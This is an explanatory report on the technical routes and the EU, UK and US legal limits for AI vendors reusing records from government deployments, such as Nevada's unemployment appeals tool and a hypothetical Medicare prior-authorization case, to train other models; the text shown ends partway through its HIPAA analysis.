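# Using data from government AI deployments to train a vendor's other models

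## What an AI system records at work, and how the records can train other models

Public agencies buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems from private companies, or vendors, to help with casework such as summarising evidence, scoring applications and drafting decisions on benefits or medical cover. The vendor often runs the system as well. The system accumulates *operational data*, meaning everything that people submit to it, everything it produces and everything the software records about its own running. These data can also help to train AI models, including models that the vendor sells to other customers. That would be a *secondary use*, a use for a purpose other than the one for which the data were collected or provided. A *downstream model* is one that a company sells or uses elsewhere after training it partly on an agency's operational data. Whether a vendor may build one depends on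 privacy law and the contract, and people disagree about whether agencies should agree to it.

Nevada's unemployment agency has bought a system of this sort from Google. Appeal hearings take place over Zoom, and according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the software compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law. It then sends a recommended decision to a referee, the official in charge of the appeal, who checks it. The agency's award entry, Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), lists "a rich data repository" among the benefits and describes a cycle in which referees' "expert decisions and feedback then refine the AI". The agency did not say there whether refining means retraining the model, or whether anyone outside Nevada would get the improved version. The cycle was still mostly a plan in March 2026,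 when The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* that the agency had been testing the tool on old appeals and meant to start using it within weeks.

### One claim, from file to appeal

An invented unemployment claim illustrates what records each step produces. Dana, a warehouse worker, quits because of a back injury and applies to the state for unemployment benefits. The state pays people who quit only if they had good cause. Dana uploads a form, a doctor's letter and two emails from a supervisor, and the agency adds wage records and the employer's reply. These documents make up the submitted file.

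The system gives the claim a score of 0.72, on a scale where 1 means that the claim almost certainly fails. It also drafts a decision denying the benefit on the ground that Dana never asked for lighter work. A reviewer at the agency strikes out a reference to a repealed section of the law and adds a sentence saying the employer told her by telephone that it had offered Dana a desk job. Then she signs the denial. Dana appeals and shows at the hearing that the desk job meant night shifts, which the doctor had ruled out. The appeal officer reverses the decision, and the state pays.

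Throughout, the software has kept usage logs, which record the agency staff's instructions to the system, the version of the model that wrote the draft, the passages of law it retrieved, and how long the reviewer had the draft open (four minutes). *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026), a guide for health organisations by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that AI tools often move data in ways that are not obvious, since a system may pull information from other systems, store it briefly, log it or turn it into outputs. An agency that counts only the documents it uploaded will therefore underestimate how much data the vendor holds.

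In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the American government, drafted federal contract terms that also define government data broadly. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) includes prompts, documents, corrections, annotations, metadata and logs. The March draft, which GSA has since revised, excludes technical figures such as processing times, provided they contain no government data and no trace of how the government used the system.

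The most valuable part is the *decision record*, which links a case to the system's recommendation, the final decision, and any human correction or appeal result. Dana's decision record starts with the doctor's letter and ends with the reversal.

### Why the records are worth more than the documents

From a doctor's letter alone, a model can learn how doctors write, but not what a competent official should do on receiving the letter. It can learn that from the decision record, which contains a real problem, an attempted answer, an expert's correction and, because Dana appealed, a second official's ruling on that correction.

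Developers otherwise pay for this kind of training data. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that companies usually hire annotators to write model answers or choose the better of two, and then have to check the annotators' work. People who edit an AI draft for their own purposes do the same job unpaid and have a stake in getting it right. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relays a report in Wired, OpenAI also sought paired records by asking contractors for files they had produced in real jobs, together with the original request behind each one.

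Medicine already has a large collection of this kind. Abridge sells software that listens to a medical visit and drafts a note, which the clinician then corrects. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with their edited versions for 30,000 de-identified visits from a deployed product of this type, covering more than 50 specialties at several American institutions. They describe the edits as, in theory, ideal supervision for training. In practice, an expert's correction can mislead a model, for example when it relies on information missing from the record. Dana's reviewer took her sentence about the desk job from a telephone call, so nothing in the file supports it. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change of this sort.

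### How records enter a model

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers. Most are *weights*, which set how strongly each small processing unit in the network affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the standard account of training. When the model makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, and the process repeats over an enormous number of examples. Each example affects the model through many tiny changes to these numbers, which later examples change again, and is not stored as a separate copy.

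Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes billions or trillions of examples, so one agency's cases add very little. They are more useful in the next stage, *fine-tuning*, when a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, specific set of data. A few thousand good decision records can make a large difference at that stage.

Misra and colleagues describe three ways to fine-tune a model on edited drafts. Here, x is the case file, y is the system's draft, and y′ is the version the reviewer signed.

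- The developer can treat y′ as the correct answer. Training then raises the average of log π(y′ | x) over all the records, where π(y′ | x) is the probability that the model, given the file x, produces exactly the text y′.
- The developer can treat the edit as a preference, y′ over y. This asks less of the reviewer, whose version has to be better than the draft without being the best possible.
- The developer can count the changes between y and y′ and train the model to keep that count low. A draft that the reviewer signs untouched has a cost of zero, so even a case without corrections carries a signal.

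Misra and colleagues tested a method that combines these signals on two writing tasks with simulated users, and found that it did better than using any one signal alone. Real officials behave less consistently than simulated users, so the result is better evidence that the method works than of how much an agency would gain from it.

A vendor can also train one model on another's outputs, which is called *distillation*. It might collect the drafts that its large, expensive system wrote for the agency and use them to train a smaller, cheaper one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The vendor would not need the documents Dana uploaded, although the draft decision repeats much of their contents.

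Two other uses of the records don't change a model's weights. In the first, the vendor keeps finished cases as a *test set* and measures each new version of its product against them to learn which version to sell. Nevada used old appeals this way, and The Nevada Independent reports that the contract required the tool to make decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten.

The other route is to set a *decision threshold*. Suppose the software drafts a denial for every claim that scores above 0.70, including Dana's, which scored 0.72. Officers then reverse 40% of the appealed denials with scores between 0.70 and 0.80, but only 5% of those with higher scores, so the vendor raises the threshold to 0.80. Anyone who runs the software with the new setting benefits from Dana's appeal, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

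In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, calls this the default pattern where businesses need answers about documents the vendor did not train on. The model's weights don't change, and once someone removes a document from the collection, the system can no longer retrieve it. Corrections typed into a session are also temporary. If the reviewer tells the system that a section of the law is no longer in force, it may write a better draft at once, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) explains that the improvement is lost once the feedback is gone. To keep it, the vendor has to store the correction or update the model.

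Retrieval can still be a secondary use. If a vendor put Dana's decision into a library that its other customers' systems search, it would be reusing the record without training a model on it.

### Four uses, and a blurred line

A vendor can put operational data to four uses, which differ in who gets the benefit.

1. **Running and repairing the agency's service.** An engineer opens the log of Dana's claim to find out why the system skipped the second page of the doctor's letter.
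2. **Improving the agency's own copy of the model.** The vendor fine-tunes on the reviewers' corrections, and only this agency's drafts stop citing the repealed section.
3. **Improving a product shared with other customers.** The same corrections go into the model that serves a dozen other states.
4. **Building a different product.** The vendor uses the appeal results to train a tool for private insurers that predicts which people will contest a denial.

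In principle, the boundary between uses 2 and 3 is clear, and existing technology can maintain it. The survey of language models describes *low-rank adaptation*, in which the developer freezes the original weights and trains an added set of numbers hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the full model. A vendor could keep a separate set for each agency. GSA's March draft is based on a similar division, in which the government has exclusive use of a model customised for it and the vendor keeps its base model.

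In many products, uses 2 and 3 are hard to separate. If all customers share one set of weights, the agency has no copy of its own to improve, so a single round of fine-tuning serves both uses. Similarly, an engineer who learns from Dana's log why the software skips pages will fix the code for every customer, and few agencies would object. Thresholds and test results are even easier to reuse in another customer's product, because they can be carried over as a number or a choice between two versions.

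Records of an AI system's work can influence another model without entering its training set, as the work of Jeong and colleagues shows. They sorted the clinicians' edits into types, had another model generate artificial edits of those types on hospital records from a public research dataset, and trained their experimental models on the artificial edits rather than on the 30,000 visits. A contract that forbade only "training on agency data" might not cover this method. GSA's March draft is broader. It includes derivative and synthetic data in the outputs it protects, and it bars the use of government data to improve the system "for any other customers".

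Separate copies also cost money to maintain. The vendor trains each add-on for a particular base model, and has to retrain and retest it when a better base model comes out. The vendor therefore has a reason to keep old decision records even when an agency permits only use 2.

### The parties

The agency decides what the system is for and is responsible for the decisions. Under European law, the agency would be the controller of the data, and the vendor would be a processor acting on the agency's instructions. In American health care, a vendor that handles patient records for a health plan is the plan's business associate.

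The vendor that signs the contract may have built only the screens that reviewers use, with one subcontractor supplying the language model and another the computers. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, a law firm's note on the June 2026 draft, lists four roles to which GSA now assigns separate duties: the model's developer, the system's operator, its integrator and the service provider. Jenner & Block adds that some of these companies have no contract with the government and may not even know that they are supporting one. Each company may have access to part of Dana's record and may have its own products to improve.

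The people in the records do not sign any of these contracts. Unlike a shop's customer, who can go elsewhere if they dislike how it handles personal data, Dana cannot take the claim to a different agency with a different vendor. Refusing to hand over the doctor's letter would probably mean losing the benefit. Nevada does not require claimants' consent before their appeals go through its tool, and state senator Dina Neal told The Nevada Independent that this was "backwards". Dana's file also contains information about other people, including the supervisor's emails, the doctor's opinion and a record that the reviewer spent four minutes on the draft.

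## Purpose limitation in European and American law

Dana gave the agency a doctor's letter so that it could decide a claim. Whether the vendor may also train a product on that letter depends first on *purpose limitation*. Under this rule, an organisation that collects personal data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. European law applies the rule to almost every organisation and to almost anything it does with personal data. The version in American federal law is older and narrower. It binds federal agencies and mainly restricts whom they may show their records to. Suppose first that Dana lives in an EU country.

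### The European rule and its compatibility test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), took effect in 2018. Under the GDPR, the agency is the *controller*, the body that decides why and how to use personal data, and the vendor is its *processor*. Article 5(1)(b) requires a controller to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Processing includes storing data, copying them and training a model on them.

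A new purpose can differ from the old one. The agency can ask people for consent, though Dana can hardly refuse an office that controls the payment. It can also rely on a law that authorises the new use, as the European Health Data Space will for some health records. If it has neither consent nor such a law, Article 6(4) requires it to weigh five factors and judge whether the purposes are compatible. Conaty notes in *Subjects' data and GDPR* that regulators have issued little guidance on this test since the GDPR arrived, and that the older guidance may still apply. The main older text is a 2013 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

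The link between the purposes is the most intuitive factor. The agency collected Dana's letter to decide a claim, and repairing the software that helps decide claims serves nearly the same purpose. A tool that predicts for private insurers which people will contest a denial has very little to do with whether Dana had good cause to quit. The lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* and a companion commentary, treats the link as a matter of degree, with compatibility harder to assume the more the focus of the purpose shifts.

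The next factor is the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller. Helbing asks what the person should reasonably have expected when the data was collected, so the agency can't change the answer for Dana by rewriting its privacy notice a year later. A shopper probably expects a shop to study its own sales, but someone who must submit medical evidence or lose an income has much less reason to expect a software company to build products from it.

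Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of data, which include health, religion, trade union membership and a few other subjects, unless a listed exception applies. The agency has an exception for Dana's letter because social security law requires it to assess medical evidence. The vendor would need a separate exception to use the letter in developing its own product, and the list contains none for commercial development.

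The agency must also consider the possible consequences for the people in the data. More of the vendor's staff might read the letter, for example, or a thief might steal the training set. It is less clear whether the test covers harm to other people. An insurer might use the vendor's tool to turn down customers who are unlikely to appeal, even though their data were never in the agency's files. Article 6(4) refers to consequences for "data subjects", which most naturally means the people whose data the controller wants to reuse. One record among thousands barely changes a model, so on this reading the factor could favour the vendor even when the product is harmful.

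Finally, the agency can consider safeguards such as encryption or *pseudonymisation*, which replaces names with codes that someone with the key can reverse. It might also leave out doctors' letters or let claimants opt out. These measures can decide a close case, but they cannot create a link between unrelated purposes. The GDPR does not assign weights to the factors, so two careful agencies could reach different answers about the same request.

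A use that passes the test still needs a *legal ground* from the list in Article 6(1), as all processing does. Companies that train models usually choose "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own interest against those of the people affected. The Article 29 Working Party, writing about the GDPR's predecessor, rejected the idea that a controller could make an incompatible use lawful by finding a new legal ground for it. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the question of purpose by citing its legitimate interests. Public authorities may not rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their tasks. They usually rely on the ground for public tasks, which, as Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 6* summarises, needs a basis in EU or national law. An agency that wants to give a vendor training data must therefore find legislation that allows this.

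### Whether model training counts as research

Article 5(1)(b) makes a significant exception for scientific research and statistics. If a controller reuses data for either purpose and takes suitable precautions, the new purpose counts as compatible with the original one. Vendors therefore have an incentive to describe model training as research.

Commercial research can qualify as scientific research under the GDPR. The regulation's preamble calls for a broad interpretation of the term that includes technological development and privately funded work. The EDPB's draft guidelines of April 2026 also cover commercial research and research that relies on AI, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026). But the draft requires the work to be genuine research. Baker Botts' *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines for Use of Personal Data for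 Scientific Research* lists six factors for judging this, including a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiable and transparent results, and autonomy.

On those factors, the study by Jeong and colleagues of clinicians' edits has a good claim to be research, since it had a stated question and published methods and results. A vendor that retrains its product every quarter, publishes nothing and judges success by sales would struggle to qualify. Many projects fall between these cases. If a vendor's research team tests whether reviewers' corrections improve drafts, writes a paper and passes the trained model to the sales department, the exception may well cover the experiment, but it is much harder to see how it covers the product.

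Health data, as a special category of data, present another obstacle. For such data, *Purpose compatibility*, guidance from the European research project PANELFIT, relies on Article 9(2), whose research exception requires a basis in EU or national law. The guidance also reports a dispute about whether researchers who use the exception must still apply the Article 6(4) test.

Under the GDPR's preamble, a purpose is not statistical if the results are used to support decisions about particular people. A vendor could count how often officers reverse denials and publish the rate, but training a model to score individual claimants would not qualify as statistics, even though training also reduces many cases to numbers.

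### Digi and the forgotten test database

The EU's highest court has considered a case about customer data copied for testing. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server fault in April 2018 and copied the details of about a third of its private customers into a separate database to run tests. It fixed the fault but did not delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker got into the test database, accessed the details of about 322,000 people and told the company. Digi reported the breach to the Hungarian regulator. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the regulator fined Digi 100 million forints for keeping identifiable customer data for almost a year and a half without a purpose.

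Digi went to court in Budapest, and the judges there asked the EU court whether copying the data into another database had changed the purpose and, if so, whether the new purpose was compatible with the original one. The Advocate General's opinion for the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022), an adviser's analysis that comes before the judgment, records that Digi had collected the data to conclude subscription contracts and that the regulator had not questioned the lawfulness of that collection.

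The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its judgment in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* in October 2022. It treated the creation of the test database as further processing and applied the Article 6(4) factors, which it read as requiring a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the new one. The court saw such a link here, because errors in a subscriber database can damage the service that subscribers pay for, and customers would expect their provider to correct them. It left the final decision on compatibility to the Hungarian court.

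Digi lost on the separate question of storage. Even if the tests were compatible, the company could not keep the copy for longer than it needed to run them and correct the errors. Digi's explanation that it had forgotten to delete the database made no difference.

The ruling on purpose helps AI vendors somewhat, because it supports using real cases to find out why a system skipped a page. The ruling on storage is harder to satisfy, because a vendor wants to keep its test set for years, and "until we stop releasing versions" sets almost no limit. The case is also a limited precedent, because Digi was a controller repairing its own system for the same customers whose data it copied. The judges did not have to consider a company that tests on one client's records in order to sell to another.

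### When a vendor sets its own purposes

A vendor normally holds an agency's data as a processor, which gives it less freedom than Digi had. Article 28 requires a contract under which the vendor processes personal data only on the agency's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. The vendor needs the agency's authorisation before hiring a subcontractor to handle the data. When the service ends, it must delete or return the data, as the agency chooses.

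Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the regulation by deciding the purposes and means of processing legally becomes the controller for that processing. The EDPB's (2022) guidelines on controllers and processors add that regulators can penalise it for exceeding its instructions. The vendor then needs its own legal ground for using data that it obtained on the promise of doing something else with them, and it must explain that use to Dana.

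Agencies can also be at fault. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the European Commission had broken the equivalent rules in its use of Microsoft 365. One reason was that the Commission's contract did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. The Commission changed its arrangements, and the Supervisor closed the case in July 2025.

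In January 2022, France's regulator, the CNIL, described how processors can lawfully reuse a client's data. According to datenrecht.ch's *CNIL*, a Swiss summary of the guidance, processors must not use the data for their own purposes on their own initiative, but the client may agree to a reuse. The client must first apply the compatibility test to the particular reuse the vendor proposes, so blanket permission in the standard terms is not enough. If the purposes are compatible, the client can authorise the reuse in writing or refuse it. If the client authorises it, the people whose data is involved must be told about the reuse and any right they have to object. The vendor becomes a controller for the new use, so it needs its own legal ground and deletion date, and it must answer people who ask what data it holds on them.

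The CNIL gave two examples of how the test applies. A processor that wanted to use the data to improve its cloud computing services might pass, given safeguards such as anonymising the data where that would suffice. A processor that wanted to use the data for advertising would find it difficult to pass. The CNIL was writing about cloud services in general, however. A social security office would have to consider that people are required to submit their data and that the data includes medical evidence, which count against the vendor under two of the five factors.

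The CNIL has since built the distinction into a draft certification scheme, *Projet de référentiel certification des sous-traitants* (2024), which has one criterion for how a processor collects its client's instructions and another for processing it carries out as a controller. An agency could ask bidders for such a certificate but would still have to judge each reuse itself.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, issued in December 2024, accepts that legitimate interests can justify developing a model if the developer shows that the processing is necessary and that people's rights do not outweigh the interest. The opinion expressly leaves aside whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. The CNIL's 2024 guidance on developing AI tells developers to apply the compatibility test when they want to train on data they gathered for something else. In the same year, the British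 regulator said that developing a generative model and developing an application from it are different purposes. If that is right, a vendor cannot treat "AI development" as a single purpose that covers everything from the agency's drafting tool to a product for insurers.

### The Privacy Act of 1974

Congress passed the American counterpart, the Privacy Act, after Watergate. It covers records about citizens and permanent residents that a federal agency keeps in a *system of records*, a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by name or identifying number. An agency may not disclose such a record without the person's written consent unless one of about a dozen exceptions applies. These rules do not apply to state agencies such as Nevada's unemployment agency, so Dana would depend on state law and on federal rules that require states to keep unemployment claims confidential.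 To see how the Act works, suppose instead that Dana had claimed federal disability benefits.

The exception closest to the European test is for a *routine use*, which the Act defines as a disclosure for a purpose compatible with the purpose of collection. How often the disclosure occurs doesn't matter. The agency writes the routine use itself, publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and gives the public 30 days to comment. It must also describe its routine uses when it asks people for information.

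American courts have disagreed about how strictly to read "compatible". In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), navy investigators had given a file on a Marine reservist to his civilian employer, the federal immigration service. The appeals court in Philadelphia found this incompatible. It required a concrete relationship between the purposes of collection and disclosure, with "some meaningful degree of convergence", similar to the link the European judges looked for in Digi. In a postal union's case in 1993, the appeals court in Washington took a looser view, suggesting that in ordinary usage a disclosure is compatible as long as it does not frustrate the purpose of collection. Under that reading, very few commercial products would be incompatible with deciding disability claims, so an agency's freedom to share records could depend on which court hears the case.

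Another exception covers statistical research. The recipient must promise in writing to use the records only for statistics, and the agency must transfer them in a form that does not identify anyone. This exception is usually useless to a vendor that wants whole decision records, with the doctor's letter linked to the result of the appeal.

When an agency hires a company to operate a system of records for an agency function, the Privacy Act's section on contractors requires the agency to apply the Act's requirements to that system. The company's employees count as agency employees for the criminal penalties, which include a fine of up to $5,000 for a deliberate unlawful disclosure. Many agencies publish a standard routine use that lets contractors see records when necessary for an agency function. Developing a vendor's product for other customers is not an agency function, so the standard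 wording does not cover it.

This protection has gaps. Contractors that only draft text from documents may argue that they do not operate a system of records. A more fundamental gap is that the Privacy Act's central prohibition is on disclosure, whereas the GDPR regulates processing. If a vendor lawfully holds Dana's record and moves it from the team that serves the government to the team that trains its products, the move is probably a disclosure, because the record has gone to people who do no work for the agency. But the Act does not address the point directly, and a vendor could argue that nothing left the company.

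Enforcement is weak too. No independent regulator can fine a vendor under the Act, whereas European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the GDPR's basic principles. A person can sue the agency for damages only if the violation was intentional or wilful, and *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) also requires proof of a financial loss. Dana would struggle to prove a financial loss from a model being trained on the letter.

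### Where the four uses fall

Both systems allow the vendor to run and repair the agency's service. In Europe the work falls within the agency's original purpose and its instructions to the vendor, and Digi supports the use of real records to correct errors. The engineer who investigates the missing page must delete the copy afterwards. In America the repair serves an agency function, and the contractor works under the same restrictions as the agency.

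Improving the agency's own copy of the model is probably lawful in both Europe and the United States if the agency makes the decision. The new purpose is close to the original one, and a claimant would not be surprised that an office learns from its mistakes. A European agency should still assess the five factors and leave out medical details that the training does not need. It should also put the instruction in writing, because a vendor that decides on its own to train the model risks becoming a controller under Article 28(10). The Privacy Act restricts this use less, since the record is still used only on behalf of the agency that collected it.

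The difficult case is a product shared with other customers. The vendor has its own commercial purpose, so in Europe it will normally be a controller for the training, perhaps jointly with the agency. It must satisfy the CNIL's conditions or their equivalent elsewhere, and the agency must have the legal power to hand over the data. The outcome depends heavily on which part of the record the vendor wants. If a reviewer deleted a reference to a repealed law, the record of that edit contains almost nothing about Dana, and an agency could approve its reuse fairly easily. Reuse of the whole decision record, including the doctor's letter, would probably not be allowed unless legislation authorised it. An American agency would need to publish a new routine use and explain why improving software for other customers is compatible with deciding disability claims. *Britt* makes that difficult, though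 the explanation might succeed under the looser view from Washington.

Training a different product, such as the tool for private insurers, is the hardest use to justify. It has no close link to the benefit claim, no claimant would expect it, and it involves health data, so it clearly fails the compatibility test in Article 6(4). American courts that follow *Britt* should reach the same result. Where courts don't follow it, the main obstacle might be political, because the agency would have to announce in the Federal Register that it meant to supply claimants' files for this purpose.

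The two laws treat decision thresholds differently. If the vendor ships the threshold of 0.80 to every customer, the number identifies nobody. The vendor still needed a compatible purpose under the GDPR, because it processed personal data, including Dana's appeal, to calculate the threshold. Under the Privacy Act, the vendor may have disclosed nothing if its authorised staff did the calculation. The same reasoning could extend to a trained model if its weights do not count as information about anyone, which is disputed.

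### British law has changed, and EU law may

Britain kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*) after leaving the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law in June 2025, and its main changes to data protection took effect in February 2026. They include a new Article 8A on further processing, which repeats the five factors and then lists purposes that count as compatible without weighing them. The list includes responding to an emergency, detecting crime and collecting tax, but not improving a commercial product.

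A vendor could make a stronger case for some model training under the British definition of research than under the EDPB's draft guidelines, which emphasise autonomy and transparent results. The British definition covers any work, commercial or not, that can reasonably be described as scientific, including technological development. Article 8A also measures compatibility against the purpose for which "the controller collected the data", so a vendor that has become a controller might claim that it collected the records for training in the first place. That claim would not help the agency, because handing over the records is itself a use for a new purpose.

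The EU's changes are still only proposals. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus*, published in November 2025, would amend the GDPR and several other laws. One new article would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states explicitly opposed the article. But on 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that includes it, renumbered as 88bis.

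According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, who could object to the processing whatever its legal ground. noyb, Max Schrems' campaign group, calls the text a "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026), arguing that companies' interests would prevail automatically and that the rights the Council mentions already exist. noyb is right that the safeguards add little to present law. Cornelißen's account does not support noyb's claim that companies would prevail automatically, although a court might well read the new article as a sign that AI companies should usually win. The EU's data protection authorities considered the article unnecessary because existing guidance already accepts legitimate interests as a possible ground, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

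Article 88bis would change less for a vendor that holds an agency's records than this dispute suggests. It concerns the legal ground for processing, and on the Article 29 Working Party's reasoning, a legal ground does not make an incompatible purpose compatible. A processor would also still have to follow its instructions. The Council's exception for health data is narrow too. Cornelißen explains that it covers only data that end up in a training set incidentally, and that a company that finds such data must delete them or, if it cannot, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Dana's letter is not in the file incidentally, because the agency asked for it.

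Two other parts of the package could matter more. The Council wants coded records to stop counting as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people in them, which would help a company that buys such records. Cornelißen adds that anyone who processes data on another's behalf would always remain under the GDPR, so the change would not exempt a vendor while it acts as the agency's processor. The package would also settle the dispute about research. Mondaq's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* describes a proposal to define scientific research and automatically treat further processing for it as compatible. A paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU proposes tying the definition to autonomy, transparency and a contribution to the public interest, criteria that routine product training would be unlikely to meet.

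*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a June draft by two parliamentary committees largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights and for automated decisions. Until the institutions agree, an agency in the EU must answer its vendor's requests under the rules that have applied since 2018.

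## What American health privacy law lets a business associate do

American health privacy law restricts how a company uses information internally as well as whom it shows the information to. It therefore covers a contractor's moving a record from the team that serves the government to the team that trains its products, while the Privacy Act does not settle whether such a move is allowed. The main health privacy statute is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the detailed regulations under it, including the Privacy Rule.

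HIPAA applies to *covered entities*, which are health plans, most care providers, and clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats. It covers *protected health information*, which is health information that identifies or could identify a person and is held by a covered entity or its contractor. Dana's letter is therefore protected health information in the doctor's files, but HIPAA does not apply to the copy at the unemployment agency, which is not a covered entity.

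Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, is a health plan. Suppose Dana has received federal disability benefits for two years and has joined Medicare's fee-for-service plan. A surgeon wants to implant a nerve stimulator to treat the back pain and asks for *prior authorization*, the plan's agreement, before treatment, to pay for it. (Medicare is running a real pilot that uses AI for prior authorization.) A vendor's software recommends refusal because it finds no record of physiotherapy. A nurse corrects a date in the draft and signs it. Dana appeals with a physiotherapist's receipts and wins, and the vendor again holds a complete record of the decision.

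The vendor is Medicare's *business associate*, a company that handles protected health information on behalf of a covered entity. HHS's guidance, *Business Associates*, lists utilization review (checking whether care is necessary and covered) among the jobs that make a company a business associate. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces HHS's explanation that the Privacy Rule did not govern business associates directly until Congress passed the HITECH Act in 2009. Before then, a vendor that misused the records had broken only its contract, but the government can now penalise the vendor itself.

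### A ban with listed exceptions

Section 164.502 of the Privacy Rule bars covered entities and business associates from using or disclosing protected health information "except as permitted or required" by the rules. A health plan that wants to use the information for a new purpose must therefore find that use among those the rules list. If it isn't listed, the plan needs the patient's written permission, however closely the new purpose resembles the old one. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an agency has to judge whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one.

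A business associate has less freedom than the plan. Unless another law requires the use, it may use the information "only as permitted or required by its business associate contract", usually called a *business associate agreement*. Under section 164.504(e), the agreement may not authorise anything that would break the Privacy Rule if the covered entity did it, with two exceptions. It may let the vendor combine several covered entities' data for their benefit, and it may let the vendor use the information for its own management and administration. So if Medicare could not use Dana's file for some purpose, it cannot authorise the vendor to do so unless one of these exceptions applies.

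A vendor that wants to train on the file has six possible justifications. It could call the training a service to the plan, part of the plan's operations, data aggregation, its own administration, or research, or it could get Dana's signed permission. Without that permission, the vendor must also make reasonable efforts to use only the minimum information necessary. For example, it does not need Dana's name or surgical history to teach a model that Medicare has withdrawn a coverage policy.

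### Work for the plan

The vendor's simplest justification for using health information is that it is doing the job Medicare hired it to do. The Privacy Rule lists preauthorization as a form of "payment", one of the core purposes for which a plan may use health information. The vendor may therefore run Dana's file through the software, and an engineer may read the log to find out why the software missed the physiotherapy.

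Payment is a poor justification for training, because its definition requires the activity to relate to the person who receives the care. Dana's coverage does not benefit when the vendor trains a model on the finished record. *Health care operations* is a better fit. It covers a list of business and quality activities that support a covered entity's main work, including quality improvement, auditing, and the improvement of payment methods and coverage policies. Fine-tuning Medicare's own copy of the model on nurses' corrections fairly clearly falls within this category. The list also includes training programmes, but these are for students and practitioners who learn under supervision, so a vendor could not rely on that entry to train a model.

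Morgan Lewis is more cautious about this second use of the data. The firm advises health organisations to avoid or limit training on protected health information unless the model runs in a closed environment developed by or for the covered entity. Even then, it advises checking first which HIPAA permission applies and what will happen to the data afterwards. A separate copy of the model for Medicare could meet those conditions, but a general-purpose model could not.

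The term "health care operations" is narrower than it sounds. Holland & Hart's *Use of PHI for Non-Patient Purposes* (2020), a law firm's analysis, stresses that it covers only the listed activities, and only if they relate to the functions that make an organisation a health plan, provider or clearinghouse. When HHS wrote the rule, it gave examples of activities the term excludes, including disclosing information for sale or barter and letting a non-health division of the same organisation use it.

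The operations must also be the plan's own. Medicare may disclose Dana's file for another covered entity's operations only if both have had a relationship with Dana, and only for a few purposes, such as improving quality or detecting fraud. If a private insurer covered Dana before Medicare did, the two could share records to evaluate Dana's care. A state health plan that never insured Dana could not receive the file on this basis, so it is hard to describe improving that plan's software as part of Medicare's operations.

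### Combining several plans' records

The exception for *data aggregation* allows some of the pooling that a shared product would need. A business associate that serves several covered entities may combine their information for analyses that relate to "the health care operations of the respective covered entities". HHS explained in 2000 that it had quality assurance and comparative analyses in mind, and that in many cases the covered entities could not lawfully pool the information themselves.

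Suppose the vendor works for Medicare and eleven state health plans. If all twelve agreements allow it, the vendor can compare how often appeals overturn refusals of nerve stimulators. It might find that refusals with scores just above 0.70 are unreliable in every plan and recommend a threshold of 0.80. This is close to the comparative analysis HHS described.

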